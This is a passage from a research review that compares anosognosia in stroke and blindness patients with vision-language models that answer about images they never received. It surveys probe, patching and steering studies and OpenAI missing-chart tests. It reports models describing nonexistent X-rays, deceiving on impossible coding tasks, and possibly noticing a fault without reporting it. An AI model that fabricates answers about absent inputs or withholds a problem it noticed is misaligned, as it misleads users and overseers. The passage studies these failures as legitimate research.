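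Blindsight and anosognosia can occur in the same person. Carota, Bianchini and colleagues (2013), in *The "Altitudinal Anton's Syndrome"*, describe a 69-year-old man who had lost the upper half of his visual field and angrily denied any problem. He did not deliberately respond to things in the blind area, but he reacted faster to a stimulus in the lower half when an identical one had appeared in the upper half. Carota and colleagues suggest that people may deny blindness only if they have both blindsight and damage to the right side of the brain. Leftover visual information might give such patients some reason to feel that they can see. One man with half of his visual field intact is weak evidence for this idea, and to test it researchers would have to look for blindsight in completely blind people who deny being blind.

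In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people who have lost some or all of their sight see things that aren't there, from simple patterns to faces, animals and whole scenes. Unlike patients with Anton syndrome, they usually know that their sight is poor and that the visions aren't real. So vivid visual experiences aren't enough to make a blind person believe that they can see. If imagery does cause some cases of Anton syndrome, these patients must also have lost the ability to tell images from perceptions, which Michel and colleagues call a failure of reality monitoring.

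*Generalized anosognosia, anosodiaphoria, and visual hallucinations with bilateral enucleation* (Rodríguez, Azariah and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who had lost both eyes and had severe damage to both frontal lobes. The patient had hallucinations, as people with Charles Bonnet syndrome do, but was also unaware of a range of deficits. The frontal damage probably explains this unawareness, since most people who lose their sight through injury or disease of the eyes know that they have lost it.

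## How do clinicians tell missing awareness from denial?

When a doctor asks about a paralysed arm, the patient may not say everything they know. A patient who has no idea that the arm is paralysed may answer "I can move it," and so may one who suspects the truth but can't bear to admit it. In some bedside interviews the doctor also asks the patient to touch the doctor's hand, then asks whether they did, but the result still depends on what the patient says. *Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014) cites a review in which estimates of how many stroke patients are unaware of their paralysis range from 1 to 77 percent. It attributes most of this variation to differences in the tests, their timing and the choice of patients.

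Researchers have therefore looked for signs of knowledge that patients don't put into words, mostly in people who deny that they are paralysed.

### Asking about someone else

*Anosognosia for plegia* (Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith, 2004) reports a study of 64 stroke patients paralysed on one side. The patients rated how well they could currently do various tasks, including some that take both hands or both legs, such as tying a knot or climbing a ladder. They also rated how well the examiner could do each task if he were in their condition. Some patients gave themselves high ratings but did not overrate the examiner. Besharati (2015), in *Cognitive, social and emotional processes in unawareness of illness following stroke*, reports that 15 to 50 percent of the unaware patients with right-sided brain damage showed this difference. Only some of the 64 were unaware, so these percentages may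 represent just a few people.

The two ratings contradict each other. If a patient believes that her body works normally, she should expect an examiner in her condition to be able to climb the ladder too. A low rating for him suggests that she has some information about the paralysis but doesn't apply it to herself, which is hard to explain if nothing about the paralysis has registered. But she may have taken "in your current condition" to mean "as a stroke patient" and answered from general knowledge about strokes.

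Marcel and colleagues' question also changes whose abilities the patient is judging. Besharati changed only the point of view. In that study, 17 unaware and 17 aware patients rated their own abilities, once from their own perspective and once as their physiotherapist would. On a scale where 100 means complete unawareness, the unaware patients' median score fell from 59 to 46. The aware patients' score hardly changed, but it was already below 10, so it could not have fallen much.

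The drop from 59 to 46 might not reflect any hidden knowledge. Patients hear what hospital staff think of their condition and can repeat it without believing it. One of Besharati's patients, an 88-year-old woman called ED, accepted on her doctors' authority that she had had a stroke. "I am not so sure, but the doctors are the experts," she said.

Unaware patients are often better at recognizing paralysis in someone else than in themselves. After watching a 40-second video of another paralysed person, Besharati's unaware group rated that person's abilities much more accurately than their own, with a median score of 24. In an earlier case Besharati describes, an unaware patient looked at photographs of people with and without disabilities and chose someone in a wheelchair as the person most like her. But when other researchers seated someone pretending to be paralysed next to three unaware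 patients, two of them denied that person's paralysis as well.

### Slowed by words about paralysis

Response times may reveal knowledge that a patient doesn't report. Nardone, Ward and colleagues (2007), in *Attention and emotion in anosognosia*, measured how quickly patients responded while words about disability competed for their attention. When the words appeared, patients who were aware of their paralysis became faster and patients who denied it became slower, so the words must have had special significance for both groups. Nardone and colleagues attribute the effect to recently learned associations, and compare the slowing to repression, in which a person keeps a painful thought out of consciousness.

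In *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010) tested 14 paralysed patients with right-sided strokes, seven of whom denied the paralysis. The patients had to hold back the ending that came automatically to each short sentence. Some sentences were about disability, some about neutral subjects and, as an important added control, some about other unpleasant subjects. Compared with the aware patients, those who denied their paralysis were slowed more by the disability sentences than by the other unpleasant ones. Asked directly, they said the disability sentences did not apply to them. Six of the seven showed this pattern individually.

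General distress can't explain the result, because other unpleasant sentences had less effect. The result suggests that some information about the disability had registered in those six patients, but it doesn't show why they denied it. Fotopoulou and colleagues propose that brain damage, particularly to the insula, stops the information from becoming part of patients' conscious sense of their own bodies. In a news release from King's College London, Fotopoulou described motor failures as "selectively, purposefully, yet unconsciously forgotten", which sounds closer to motivated denial. The response times fit either explanation.

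Repeated questioning by doctors may also explain these results. Doctors probably question patients who deny their paralysis more often than patients who admit it. After a week of this, a sentence about a useless arm might remind a patient of an annoying argument, even if the paralysis had never registered. We would also expect recently learned associations if this were the cause. To rule it out, researchers would need to compare patients whom doctors had questioned equally often.

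### One hand or two

A patient who denies the paralysis but privately knows about it should still plan around it. Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2010), in *Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment*, tested this with 30 patients who had damage to the right side of the brain. The patients first rated their own abilities on a questionnaire. They then did tasks that are easier with two hands but possible with one, and the researchers scored their approach. If the task were lifting a tray of glasses, for example, someone who knows that one arm is paralysed might put the good hand under the middle of the tray, while someone who doesn't might lift one end and spill the glasses.

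Patients who denied their paralysis tended to start tasks as if both hands worked. This is evidence that they weren't just hiding the problem out of embarrassment, which would give them no reason to risk an accident. The lifelong habit of using two hands probably doesn't explain the behavior either, because patients who are aware of their paralysis have the same habit.

The two measures did not always agree, and feedback affected them differently. Cocchini later compared the questionnaire with another indirect test, and 27 percent of patients got different results on the two. Of all the patients, 21 percent seemed unaware only on the questionnaire, and 6 percent said on the questionnaire that they were impaired but seemed unaware on the other test.

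The share of patients who seem to have hidden knowledge depends on the test. In *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness in patients* (2011), Moro, Pernigo and colleagues found implicit awareness in five of 12 unaware patients, whereas Fotopoulou and colleagues found it in six of seven. Besharati and colleagues point out that one team tested behaviour, the other used a verbal task, and both samples were small. Moro and colleagues also looked for emergent awareness, which appears only when a patient tries to carry out an action.

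### Cold water in the ear

In 1987 Stefano Cappa and colleagues reported that putting cold water in the ear, which stimulates the organ of balance, could briefly restore awareness in patients who denied their paralysis. Only a handful of patients took part, and Besharati and colleagues stress that the effect was temporary.

Even a brief recovery of awareness shows that the stroke had not destroyed the patient's capacity to recognize the paralysis, since the damage was the same before and after. The recovery also seems hard to explain if patients deny the paralysis to protect themselves, because cold water doesn't make paralysis less upsetting. A defender of that idea could reply that dizziness disrupts whatever mental effort keeps the knowledge out of awareness. *Anosognosia as motivated unawareness*, a review that argues for psychological defence, counts changes in awareness over time as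 evidence for that view. But a damaged monitoring system that worked only some of the time would also produce such changes.

The water may simply draw the patient's attention to the neglected side of the body. Besharati and colleagues describe a later study of five patients in which researchers tried three other treatments that can relieve neglect. One patient temporarily became more aware of the paralysis without any improvement in neglect, while two others remained unaware even though their neglect improved. Attention and awareness therefore seem able to recover separately, though three patients are weak evidence.

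### Watching oneself on video

Besharati and colleagues describe LM, a paralyzed 76-year-old woman who said that she could walk and clap, and who remembered walking around the ward. In 2009, Fotopoulou and three colleagues showed her a 90-second video of herself answering questions about her paralysis. She immediately said that she hadn't been very realistic, and she was still aware of the paralysis a month later. Her scores on tests of memory and planning had not changed, so a general improvement in her thinking is unlikely to explain the recovery. But her stroke was recent, and many patients recover awareness within weeks without treatment.

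Besharati repeated the procedure with ED and with FG, a 70-year-old man. ED first watched herself 15 days after her stroke. On a scale where 10 means complete unawareness of the arm's paralysis, her score fell from 8 to 4.5. Five days later it had gone back up, and a second viewing brought it down to 1. By day 41 she knew she couldn't move her arm, but she still claimed she could walk. Besharati then showed her a video that included her leg. When asked whether she could get out of bed without help, she said, "No I can't, yet I think I can." After two more sessions she acknowledged both problems, and she still did on day 82.

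FG's case is a better test of whether the video made the difference. He watched it 89 days after his stroke, and three assessments over the previous 17 days had found no change. When the examiner asked whether he could lift his leg, he replied, "Yes, I can, but in the video the leg did not move." His awareness improved gradually, and the change was statistically significant only in assessments from two weeks later onward.

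These patients had already failed to move their limbs in front of a doctor. The video gave them the same evidence in a different form, so a lack of evidence can't explain their earlier denial. Watching from the outside may have helped, and so may not trying to move at the time, since they then couldn't mistake an intention for a movement. The experiments don't separate these possibilities.

Neither of Besharati's cases had a control condition. ED also answered the same questions many times, and Besharati and colleagues repeat a warning that patients may learn the "correct" answer without becoming aware. ED's distress makes that less likely, since she cried after several sessions and once asked what she was going to do if she couldn't get out of her chair. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, by Kim and colleagues (2025), found mixed results across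 treatments. Video feedback and exercises that confront patients with their errors were among the more promising.

### Admitting the problem and carrying on

Some patients acknowledge a disability but don't seem to care about it, a condition Babinski called anosodiaphoria. Such a patient might agree that her left arm is paralysed without showing concern. Questions about what she knows would reveal nothing unusual, because the problem is in how she reacts to that knowledge.

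Other patients admit that they are paralysed but try to stand up and walk. Marcel and colleagues found that unawareness of the consequences of paralysis was more widespread and lasted longer than unawareness of the paralysis itself. ED, for example, said "even with the stroke, I can still walk". These patients are a better guide to what can go wrong in a model than patients with anosodiaphoria, because a model needs to take a missing X-ray into account when it answers but doesn't need to be upset about it.

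### Four cases for a model

Suppose the chest X-ray fails to upload and the model answers "a rib fracture". The clinical experiments suggest four possible explanations for this answer.

There may be no signal, which is very unlikely when the whole image is missing but plausible when resizing has erased a hairline fracture.

Alternatively, there is a signal but nothing uses it. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) describes something similar in text models whose weights were stored at lower precision to save memory. A probe could identify the change almost perfectly from the models' activations, but the models couldn't report it.

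Alternatively, the model may detect that the X-ray is missing but not report it. The missing image affects how the model reaches its answer, but the answer describes only a fracture. This is suppressed reporting, the counterpart of motivated denial in a patient.

Finally, the model may report the problem but ignore it in its conclusion. Vohra's hedged mirages are the clearest example so far, because Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that there was no image but still entered melanoma as the diagnosis.

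| Case | Probe comparing valid and invalid inputs | Changed question or answer format | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | At chance | The model still can't tell valid from invalid inputs | The same for both |
| Signal that nothing uses | Above chance | The model still can't tell them apart | The same for both |
| Noticed but not reported | Above chance | The model reports the problem, mostly when there is one | Lower for invalid inputs, even if the answer sounds certain |
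| Reported but ignored | Above chance | The report is already there; a format that ties the conclusion to it may change the conclusion | High for the conclusion, despite the report |

A probe can only distinguish "no signal" from the other cases. Like Fotopoulou and colleagues' response times, it can show that information is present but not what happens to it.

An experimenter could learn more by changing the question. She could adapt Marcel and colleagues' method and ask, "If a radiologist received exactly this message, what could she tell from it?" She could also change the format by adding "no image received" to the possible diagnoses. Either change needs a comparison with valid X-rays, because the model may simply become more likely to say no, as He and Chen's models partly did. The result is evidence of noticing only if the model gets better at telling valid inputs from invalid ones.

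Even then, the new question may have prompted the model to notice. A model that didn't check for an X-ray when asked about the fracture might check when asked whether one arrived. Moro and colleagues' emergent awareness presents the same problem, since a patient who admits the paralysis after trying to clap may not have known a minute earlier. To show that a model noticed the first time, researchers need evidence from the original run, such as lower confidence or a remark about the image in its reasoning.

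Lower confidence doesn't show that the model has identified why it should be less sure, since a faint fracture on a good X-ray can also lower confidence. A better test would use questions that can almost be answered from their wording alone. Removing the image makes these questions only slightly harder, so if confidence still falls, added difficulty can't be the reason.

The cases can also occur together in one model. It might reliably report missing files, detect blank images without reporting them, and have no signal that an X-ray belongs to another patient.

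### Where the comparison breaks down

A patient with anosognosia has a damaged brain, whereas a model whose upload fails is undamaged and only lacks its input, more like a healthy doctor on the phone who comments on a scan that never arrived. Reducing the precision of a model's weights is closer to a lesion, but in Izawa and colleagues' experiments, showing the models their own output did not help them the way video helped LM.

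The model also has no earlier sight to compare with its present input. A newly blind person has decades of it, and on Michel and colleagues' account people discover a loss by making that comparison. Training may have taught a text-only model that a question about a fracture usually comes with an image, but that is a general expectation, and nothing changes during the conversation to contradict it.

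Training shapes how models reply. One model might learn to write "No image came through" whenever a question mentions an X-ray and there are no image tokens, while another might learn that answering directly scores better than reporting that the image is missing. A patient can also learn the expected answer, as ED may have done in part, but she wasn't trained on thousands of graded examples before her examination. A model's reports about itself are therefore even weaker evidence than a patient's.

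Finally, similar behaviour doesn't show a similar mechanism. Marcel and colleagues concluded that unawareness of paralysis isn't a single condition, even among people who have had strokes. Some of their patients didn't notice failed movements when they happened, while others noticed and quickly forgot. If the same denial has several causes in people, we can hardly tell from a model's confident answer which of those causes, if any, the model shares.

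The clinical methods apply to models better than the diagnoses do. A clinician has to infer from a slow response that the patient has registered something, and the patient remembers the last test. Researchers with access to a model's weights can read its activations directly, remove the image without changing the question, and run each test on a model that has no memory of the previous one.

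## Do models carry an internal sign that the input is bad?

Researchers usually look for a signal in a model's activations by training a probe. Suppose they want to know whether a model represents blurred X-rays differently from sharp ones. They run the model on a few hundred of each and save the activations at one layer, which turns every X-ray into a long list of numbers, h. A probe based on logistic regression then computes

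p = σ(w · h + b)

where w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result, p, is the estimated probability that the X-ray was blurred. With just two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and b = −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82. Training adjusts w and b until the estimates fit the labels as well as they can. The probe is linear because it only adds up weighted activations. The model itself doesn't change.

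The researchers then test the probe on X-rays that it didn't train on, and they have to keep the two sets properly separate. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on construction sites, used 355 pairs of images and always put both images of a pair in the same set. Otherwise the probe might have succeeded by recognizing a scene from training. Many studies report AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random bad input above a random good one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

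A probe could almost certainly tell a failed upload from a successful one, but this would prove very little, because a one-line program that counts image tokens would do just as well. It also would not show whether the model uses the signal. Studies are more informative when both groups of inputs contain an image.

### Mirages with the image in place

Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for signs that a model isn't using the image it was given when it answers a question. The answer alone can't show this, so they ran each question with and without the image, and labelled the answer given with the image by comparing the two runs.

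They called an answer mirage-like if both runs reached the same conclusion in similar words. To measure similarity, they counted how often each word occurred in the two replies and required a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means identical proportions of words. They called an answer non-mirage-like if the reply without the image stated that the image was missing or that the model couldn't answer. They discarded cases where the model made something up without the image but answered differently with it, since the image might have helped or might just have led the model to make up something else.

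The labels are only a rough guide to whether a model used the image. A model might correctly read a healthy X-ray and answer "no pneumonia", then guess the same thing in the same words when the X-ray is missing. Its first answer would be labelled mirage-like even though the model had read the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues tried two other labelling rules but kept this one because the others lowered the probes' accuracy. Choosing the rule this way is reasonable for building a detector, but it makes finding a signal more likely.

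Different kinds of question tend to get different labels, so a probe could learn to recognize the topic. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write four paraphrases of each question. Paraphrasing sometimes changed the label. They then paired one mirage-like answer with one non-mirage-like answer to nearly the same question about the same image, taking at most one pair from each question.

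They recorded activations at four places in the language model: the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads and adds to), the output of each layer's feed-forward network, the output of its attention step, and the output of each attention head. They trained four kinds of probe: logistic regression on a single layer, a small neural network, logistic regression on all the layers joined together, and a difference probe, which used the activations from the run with the image minus those from the run without it.

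The main results cover two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. These are the accuracies of probes trained on paired data from the residual stream and of a simple classifier given only the words of the answer. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Model and benchmark | Words of the answer | Logistic regression | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 62% | 75% | 97% |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 58% | 65% | 91% |
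| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 67% | 68% | 71% |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 59% | 72% | 96% |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 55% | 58% | 79% |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 45% | 57% | 76% |

Logistic regression on a single answer beat the word classifier by 13 points for both models on the radiology questions of VQA-RAD. On the other two benchmarks the advantage was mostly small, and for Ovis on MedXpertQA it was about one point. But when the researchers trained on all their labelled answers instead of pairs, the word classifier usually did better than logistic regression on the residual stream.

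The difference probe's much higher scores, up to 97 percent, are partly a result of how the test is constructed. The label depends on whether the model's replies with and without the image match, and the probe receives the difference in activations between those two runs. The activations should be similar when both replies describe clear lungs, but should differ a lot, and in much the same way each time, when one describes clear lungs and the other is a request for the missing X-ray. The probe could therefore get most of these cases right by detecting whether the two replies match.

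The model can't make that comparison either, because in a real conversation it has only one of the two runs, with the image or without it. An outside program could run every question both ways and compute the difference, but then the program would be doing the monitoring.

Even the single-answer result is weaker evidence of a warning sign than it sounds. Ben-Levi and colleagues fed the finished conversation back through the model and, in most of their tests, averaged the activations over the words of the answer, so the signal may have appeared only as the model wrote. All the images were also genuine and matched their questions, so the probes were detecting answers that didn't depend on the image rather than bad images.

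The researchers also probed the vision encoder and the projector and found no signal in either. This was inevitable for the paired data, because both answers in a pair concern the same image. A standard encoder never receives the question, so its output is the same for both.

The suggestion that some mirages come from textual cues and others from a spurious internal image rests largely on how much easier VQA-RAD was to probe. GPT-5-mini judged that a person would need the image for 98 percent of the mirage-like VQA-RAD questions, compared with 58 percent for MMMU-Pro and 50 percent for MedXpertQA. The researchers also measured how much a question's wording helps Ovis towards the right answer:

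PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

The average was −0.41 for VQA-RAD, 1.20 for MMMU-Pro and 0.30 for MedXpertQA. So the wording didn't help on VQA-RAD, and Ovis's mirages there must have come from something else, perhaps an imagined X-ray.

That is possible, but VQA-RAD also differs in format. Its questions are yes/no or open-ended, while the other two benchmarks are multiple-choice, and this could affect how easy the answers are to tell apart. One of the study's own checks also counts against the idea, because probes trained only on the MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA questions that seemed to need the image did no better than probes trained on the rest. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the two mechanisms a hypothesis, and they did not test it by altering the activations.

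### Probes for unanswerable questions

Other researchers have trained probes directly on whether a question can be answered from the image. *The First to Know* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained a linear probe on the scores that a model assigns to every possible first token of its reply (32,000 of them for LLaVA). The probe identified unanswerable questions in VizWiz, a dataset of blind users' photographs and questions, with an AUROC of about 0.9, even though the first word of a reply is usually something uninformative like "The". The probe worked about as well when the model was asked the question as when it was asked whether the question was answerable. The scores for later tokens were less informative, so the model seems to lose information about answerability as it commits to an answer.

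CLIP, which supplies the vision encoder for LLaVA and many other models, also did very well on this task. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of bias in the datasets, because the inappropriate inputs look so different from normal ones. But when a blind user's photograph is bad, much of the problem is that it looks different from a normal one, and it would be odd if an encoder didn't register heavy blur or a thumb over the lens. So a signal of this kind of damage probably exists before the language model processes the image, and it doesn't require any understanding of what the user wants to know.

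The test built by He and Chen removes that shortcut, since a probe given only the photograph or only the question does no better than chance on it. They gave both to two small Qwen models and probed the activations at the last token of the prompt. Probes on the best layers separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a score of about 91 percent. The models must therefore have combined the photograph and the question into a representation that differs between the two cases before they began to reply.

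They also found the direction in activation space that separates the two groups when the prompt asks whether a question is answerable, then applied it to activations from ordinary prompts, which only ask for a reply. In the larger model the AUROC was 0.94, about the same as with a direction derived from ordinary prompts. So this model's activations carry the information even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, although the model almost never declines to answer unless asked whether the question is answerable.

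Whether the signal means "this can't be answered" in general is less clear. He and Chen tested a version of the first-token probe that did well on their own questions, but its AUROC on two other benchmarks was 0.57 and 0.56. Their trained method, which relies partly on the activations, reached only 0.57 and 0.58. A probe that works on one set of questions and fails on another may have learned to detect only what was missing in the first set, such as parts of objects hidden behind other objects.

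*Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (Kim, Song and Lim, 2026) reports an even more negative result. The study tested an older model, InstructBLIP, on 10,000 questions from UNK-VQA, a benchmark whose makers altered either the image or the question. Kim, Song and Lim tried to identify unanswerable questions using the model's confidence, CLIP's measure of how well the image matched the question, and several probes of internal features, but no method had an AUROC above about 0.54. Blanking out the part of the image that the question was about lowered the model's confidence by 0.14 on average, against 0.03 for a random patch of the same size, so the model was clearly using the right part of the image. But the size of that drop distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions no better than chance (AUROC 0.50).

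This seems to conflict with the score of 0.9, especially since Zhao and colleagues got nearly the same score with another version of InstructBLIP. The data probably explain much of the gap. Only 23 percent of the unanswerable questions that Kim and colleagues used were labelled as lacking something important in the image. The others were hard to understand, had several plausible answers or needed specialist knowledge, and there is no reason to expect one signal to cover all of these. The probes also used different features, since Kim and colleagues took theirs from the question and from the component that passes visual information to the language model, not from the point where the reply begins.

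For *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) used a physics simulator to make 702 pairs of short videos. In one video of each pair the outcome is clear, and in the other a wall hides it or the video stops while dice are still tumbling. They made another 702 test pairs by asking unanswerable questions about the videos with clear outcomes. They trained a probe on one kind of problem and tested it on another, so a probe that had only learned to detect walls would fail on tumbling dice.

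For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe trained on walls had an AUROC of 0.76 on interrupted videos, and one trained on interrupted videos had 0.88 on walls. Scores across all twelve combinations ranged from 0.57 to 0.91. They are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best of 37 layers for each combination after seeing the results. Most scores barely changed when the researchers kept only the unanswerable videos that the model had answered confidently, so the probes weren't just detecting that the model was about to decline.

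### Predicting a mistake before the first word

Related probes are trained to predict whether a model is about to hallucinate. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, had GPT-4 label each model's answers, and trained small neural networks on activations from before the model generated its first token. Probes on the final layer at the last token of the question scored between 0.90 and 0.93 for seven of the eight models. Probes on the vision encoder alone scored between 0.61 and 0.79, so most of the useful information seems to appear after the model has combined the image with the question.

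A probe can score well here by detecting the type of question. The models hallucinated on 47 percent of questions about video and the order of events but on only about 6 or 7 percent of questions in the easiest groups, so the group alone predicts much of the risk. Averaged over models, the probe's score was 0.87 on the whole collection but lower within each of the eight groups, and on the video questions it was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The probe still works within most groups, so it detects more than the type of question.

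However, the score predicts errors, and most of these images were good. A high score could mean that the image is too dark or that the arithmetic is hard. An engineer could use it to decide which answers to hold back, but a patient whose upload failed needs to be told that the X-ray is missing.

### Detail that never reaches the answer

Sometimes the image is good and the encoder captures it, but the answer is still wrong. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models a square grid of coloured cells and a key such as white = 0, red = 1, blue = 2, and asked them to write out the grid as numbers. Qwen3-VL-8B got 71 percent of the cells right on a 4 by 4 grid but only 35 percent on a 12 by 12 grid, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing among three colours. GPT-5-mini made at least one error on every 9 by 9 grid, while Gemini 3 Flash wrote out 97 percent of these grids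 without error.

The researchers then trained a probe on the output of Qwen's vision encoder. The probe recovered every cell of a 32 by 32 grid, while the full model was nearly guessing on a grid with about a seventh as many cells. The researchers call this gap "digital agnosia", after the neurological condition in which people can see things but can't recognize them.

The comparison favours the probe, which had been trained on coloured grids when the model had not. A 32 by 32 grid also places exactly one cell in each of the encoder's patches, so the probe only had to read one colour per patch. The model had to write out a long list of numbers while keeping track of its position in the grid. In both of the open models that Zhang and colleagues mapped this way, accuracy fell towards the right and the bottom of the grid, as it would if the models were losing count. Some of the detail may therefore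 have reached the language model and been lost only when it wrote the answer.

A model can have information about the picture without having any information that something has gone wrong. The encoder's output contains the colour of every cell, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the model detects that its list is wrong. Similarly, a hairline fracture might survive resizing and encoding and still be missing from the answer. A check for bad images would not catch the error, because the image was fine.

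### Models that can't tell they have been compressed

The gap between a readable internal signal and what the model reports is widest in Izawa and colleagues' experiments on quantisation, the practice of storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. They made 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four language models with 16-bit weights, then asked each version, including the originals, whether anything was wrong with it, whether it was quantised, and how many bits its weights had. They used 240 variants of the questions and shuffled the answer options. The 8-bit versions answered much like the originals. Some 4-bit versions answered "quantised" more often, but others didn't, and the results varied widely with the compression method.

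By contrast, a probe on the activations was correct almost 100 percent of the time immediately after the first compressed layer. At the input layer, which the researchers had left uncompressed, it was correct a third of the time, as expected from guessing among three options.

This is less surprising than it sounds, for much the same reason as with missing image tokens. Rounding the weights shifts the activations in a consistent way, and the probe had examples from all three versions to compare. A compressed model has only its own activations and no record of what they were like before compression, so even a large shift wouldn't stand out.

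Izawa and colleagues then borrowed the idea behind the video treatment for paralysed patients. They showed each model a response it had written earlier and repeated the questions. The answers hardly changed. But the text contained almost no trace of the compression, and a probe trained to sort the responses by number of bits was right less than 40 percent of the time. The video plainly showed the patient LM her failure to move, but the models' earlier responses barely showed their deficit, so the experiment doesn't tell us much about whether a model could learn from output that was obviously wrong. With training, models could pick out the 4-bit text more than 85 percent of the time when it appeared next to the other two, but they still did little better than chance on a single text.

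The researchers also trained a small add-on, shared by all three versions, to answer the question about bits. Since the prompts were identical, it had to rely on the activations, and it soon reached 100 percent accuracy. This shows that a model can learn to report such a signal. But on models compressed by a different method, the add-on called every 8-bit model a 16-bit one, and its accuracy dropped sharply even when the researchers only changed a setting within the original method. It had learned to recognize particular rounding patterns. A model trained to report black squares could similarly fail to report white ones.

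### Changing the signal to see if the report changes

A probe may detect a signal inside the model that the input is bad, even if that signal has no effect on the answer. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change only the signal and see whether the answer changes.

They can do this by patching, which means copying activations from one run into another. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) applies the method to pairs of pictures, such as a blue banana and a yellow one. Copying the activations of the last token, the usual practice with text models, changed only 2 to 10 percent of the answers. Copying those of the text tokens changed at most 2 percent. The answers changed substantially only when the copied activations included those of the image tokens, because the visual information is spread across them. A failed patch may mean only that the researchers intervened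 in the wrong place.

The alternative is steering. Researchers average the activations for unanswerable inputs, subtract the average for answerable ones, and get a direction v. They then add some amount of it while the model is working:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α makes the activations look more like those for an unanswerable input, and a negative α does the opposite.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, did this with text models that had to answer questions from a passage. With α at 2, the models declined 97 percent of unanswerable questions and 95 percent of answerable ones. With α at −2, they declined 19 percent and 2 percent. The direction clearly controls whether the models decline, but this is unsurprising because the researchers had tried many directions and kept the one that most increased the probability of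 the word "unanswerable". The same direction could also separate answerable from unanswerable questions on datasets it didn't come from, which is more interesting. Its detection rate fell by 7 points on those datasets, while an ordinary trained probe's fell by 30.

Pramono and colleagues ran the same test on vision-language models, taking the direction from one kind of video and applying it to another. When the prompt allowed Qwen3-VL-8B to say "I don't know", adding the direction raised abstention on clear videos from 11 to 54 percent, and subtracting it lowered abstention on unanswerable ones from 67 to 32 percent. The drop is stronger evidence than the rise, because pushing a model hard enough in some direction might make it refuse for many reasons. On the unanswerable videos, the model was already declining correctly, and it stopped in about half of those cases when the researchers weakened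 the signal.

With an ordinary prompt that didn't mention declining, adding the direction had almost no effect on Qwen, whose abstention rate on clear videos rose from 0 to 1 percent. The other two models abstained more often even with this prompt, with Gemma 4 rising from 3 to 17 percent and LLaVA-NeXT-Video from 13 to 50 percent. So whether the signal affects the answer depends on the model and, at least for Qwen, on whether the prompt mentions declining.

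A training experiment by He and Chen is a reason for caution. They added a penalty that pushed a model's activations during ordinary answering towards the positions they take when the prompt asks for a judgement. Accuracy rose only from 76.7 to 77.3 percent. The gain should have been much larger if position along that direction decided whether the model declines. Perhaps the penalty moved the activations too little to matter, or perhaps the direction mostly accompanies the decision without causing it.

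These steering experiments used text passages and simulated videos, not blank or missing images. They also measured whether the model declined, which it can do without reporting the fault. In the failed X-ray example, a researcher could strengthen the suspected signal when the model is about to describe a rib fracture. If the model then said it can't give medical advice, she would have found a way to make it refuse. If it instead said that no X-ray had come through, and stopped saying so when she weakened the signal, she would have good evidence that the report depends on the signal.

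## Do models notice the problem and fail to say so?

In OpenAI's December 2025 missing-chart test, any attempt at an answer counts as a failure. OpenAI reported separate results for prompts with strict format rules, such as "Only output an integer", and for more lenient prompts.

| Model | Failures under strict output rules | Failures under lenient output rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
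| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

When the chart was missing, GPT-5.2 failed to say so 35 percentage points more often under strict prompts than under lenient ones. The strict prompts required an integer answer, so the model could report the missing chart only by disobeying. OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction over abstaining. The strict and lenient prompts may have asked about different charts, but GPT-5.1 failed equally often on both, so the strict ones were probably no harder to decline.

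GPT-5.2 declined 46 percent of the lenient questions, so it can detect a missing chart at least some of the time. An inability to detect one is a poor explanation for why it declined only 11 percent of the strict questions. But the answers don't show whether it noticed the missing chart in the strict runs, because the user sees an integer either way. It may have noticed and given a number anyway, which would be suppressed reporting. Or the demand for an integer may have led it to look for a number without checking for a chart.

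The format can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 still failed more than half the time under the lenient rules, 20 percentage points more often than GPT-5.1. A few of those failures may have been harmless, since an openly hypothetical answer also counts as an attempt. A general decline in honesty seems unlikely, because from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 the rate of deception in ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7 to 1.6 percent, and the failure rate with a broken browsing tool stayed at about 9 percent.

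GPT-5.2 also did worse on impossible coding tasks, with a deception rate of 25.6 percent, compared with 17.6 percent for GPT-5.1. When a task didn't match the code it was given, the model tended to write the whole missing codebase. Perhaps it had become more likely to fill in whatever a request referred to but didn't include, whether code or a chart. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described a similar tendency on health questions. GPT-5.4 asked for context much less than GPT-5.2 did, and its main weaknesses included failing to ask when information might be missing.

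### Prompts that presuppose an image

Asadi and colleagues repeated their test of 200 questions without images, adding an instruction common in evaluations. They told each model that it was a helpful vision-language assistant and instructed it, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Most models then produced mirages for 90 to 100 percent of the questions, compared with an average of a little over 60 percent without the instruction.

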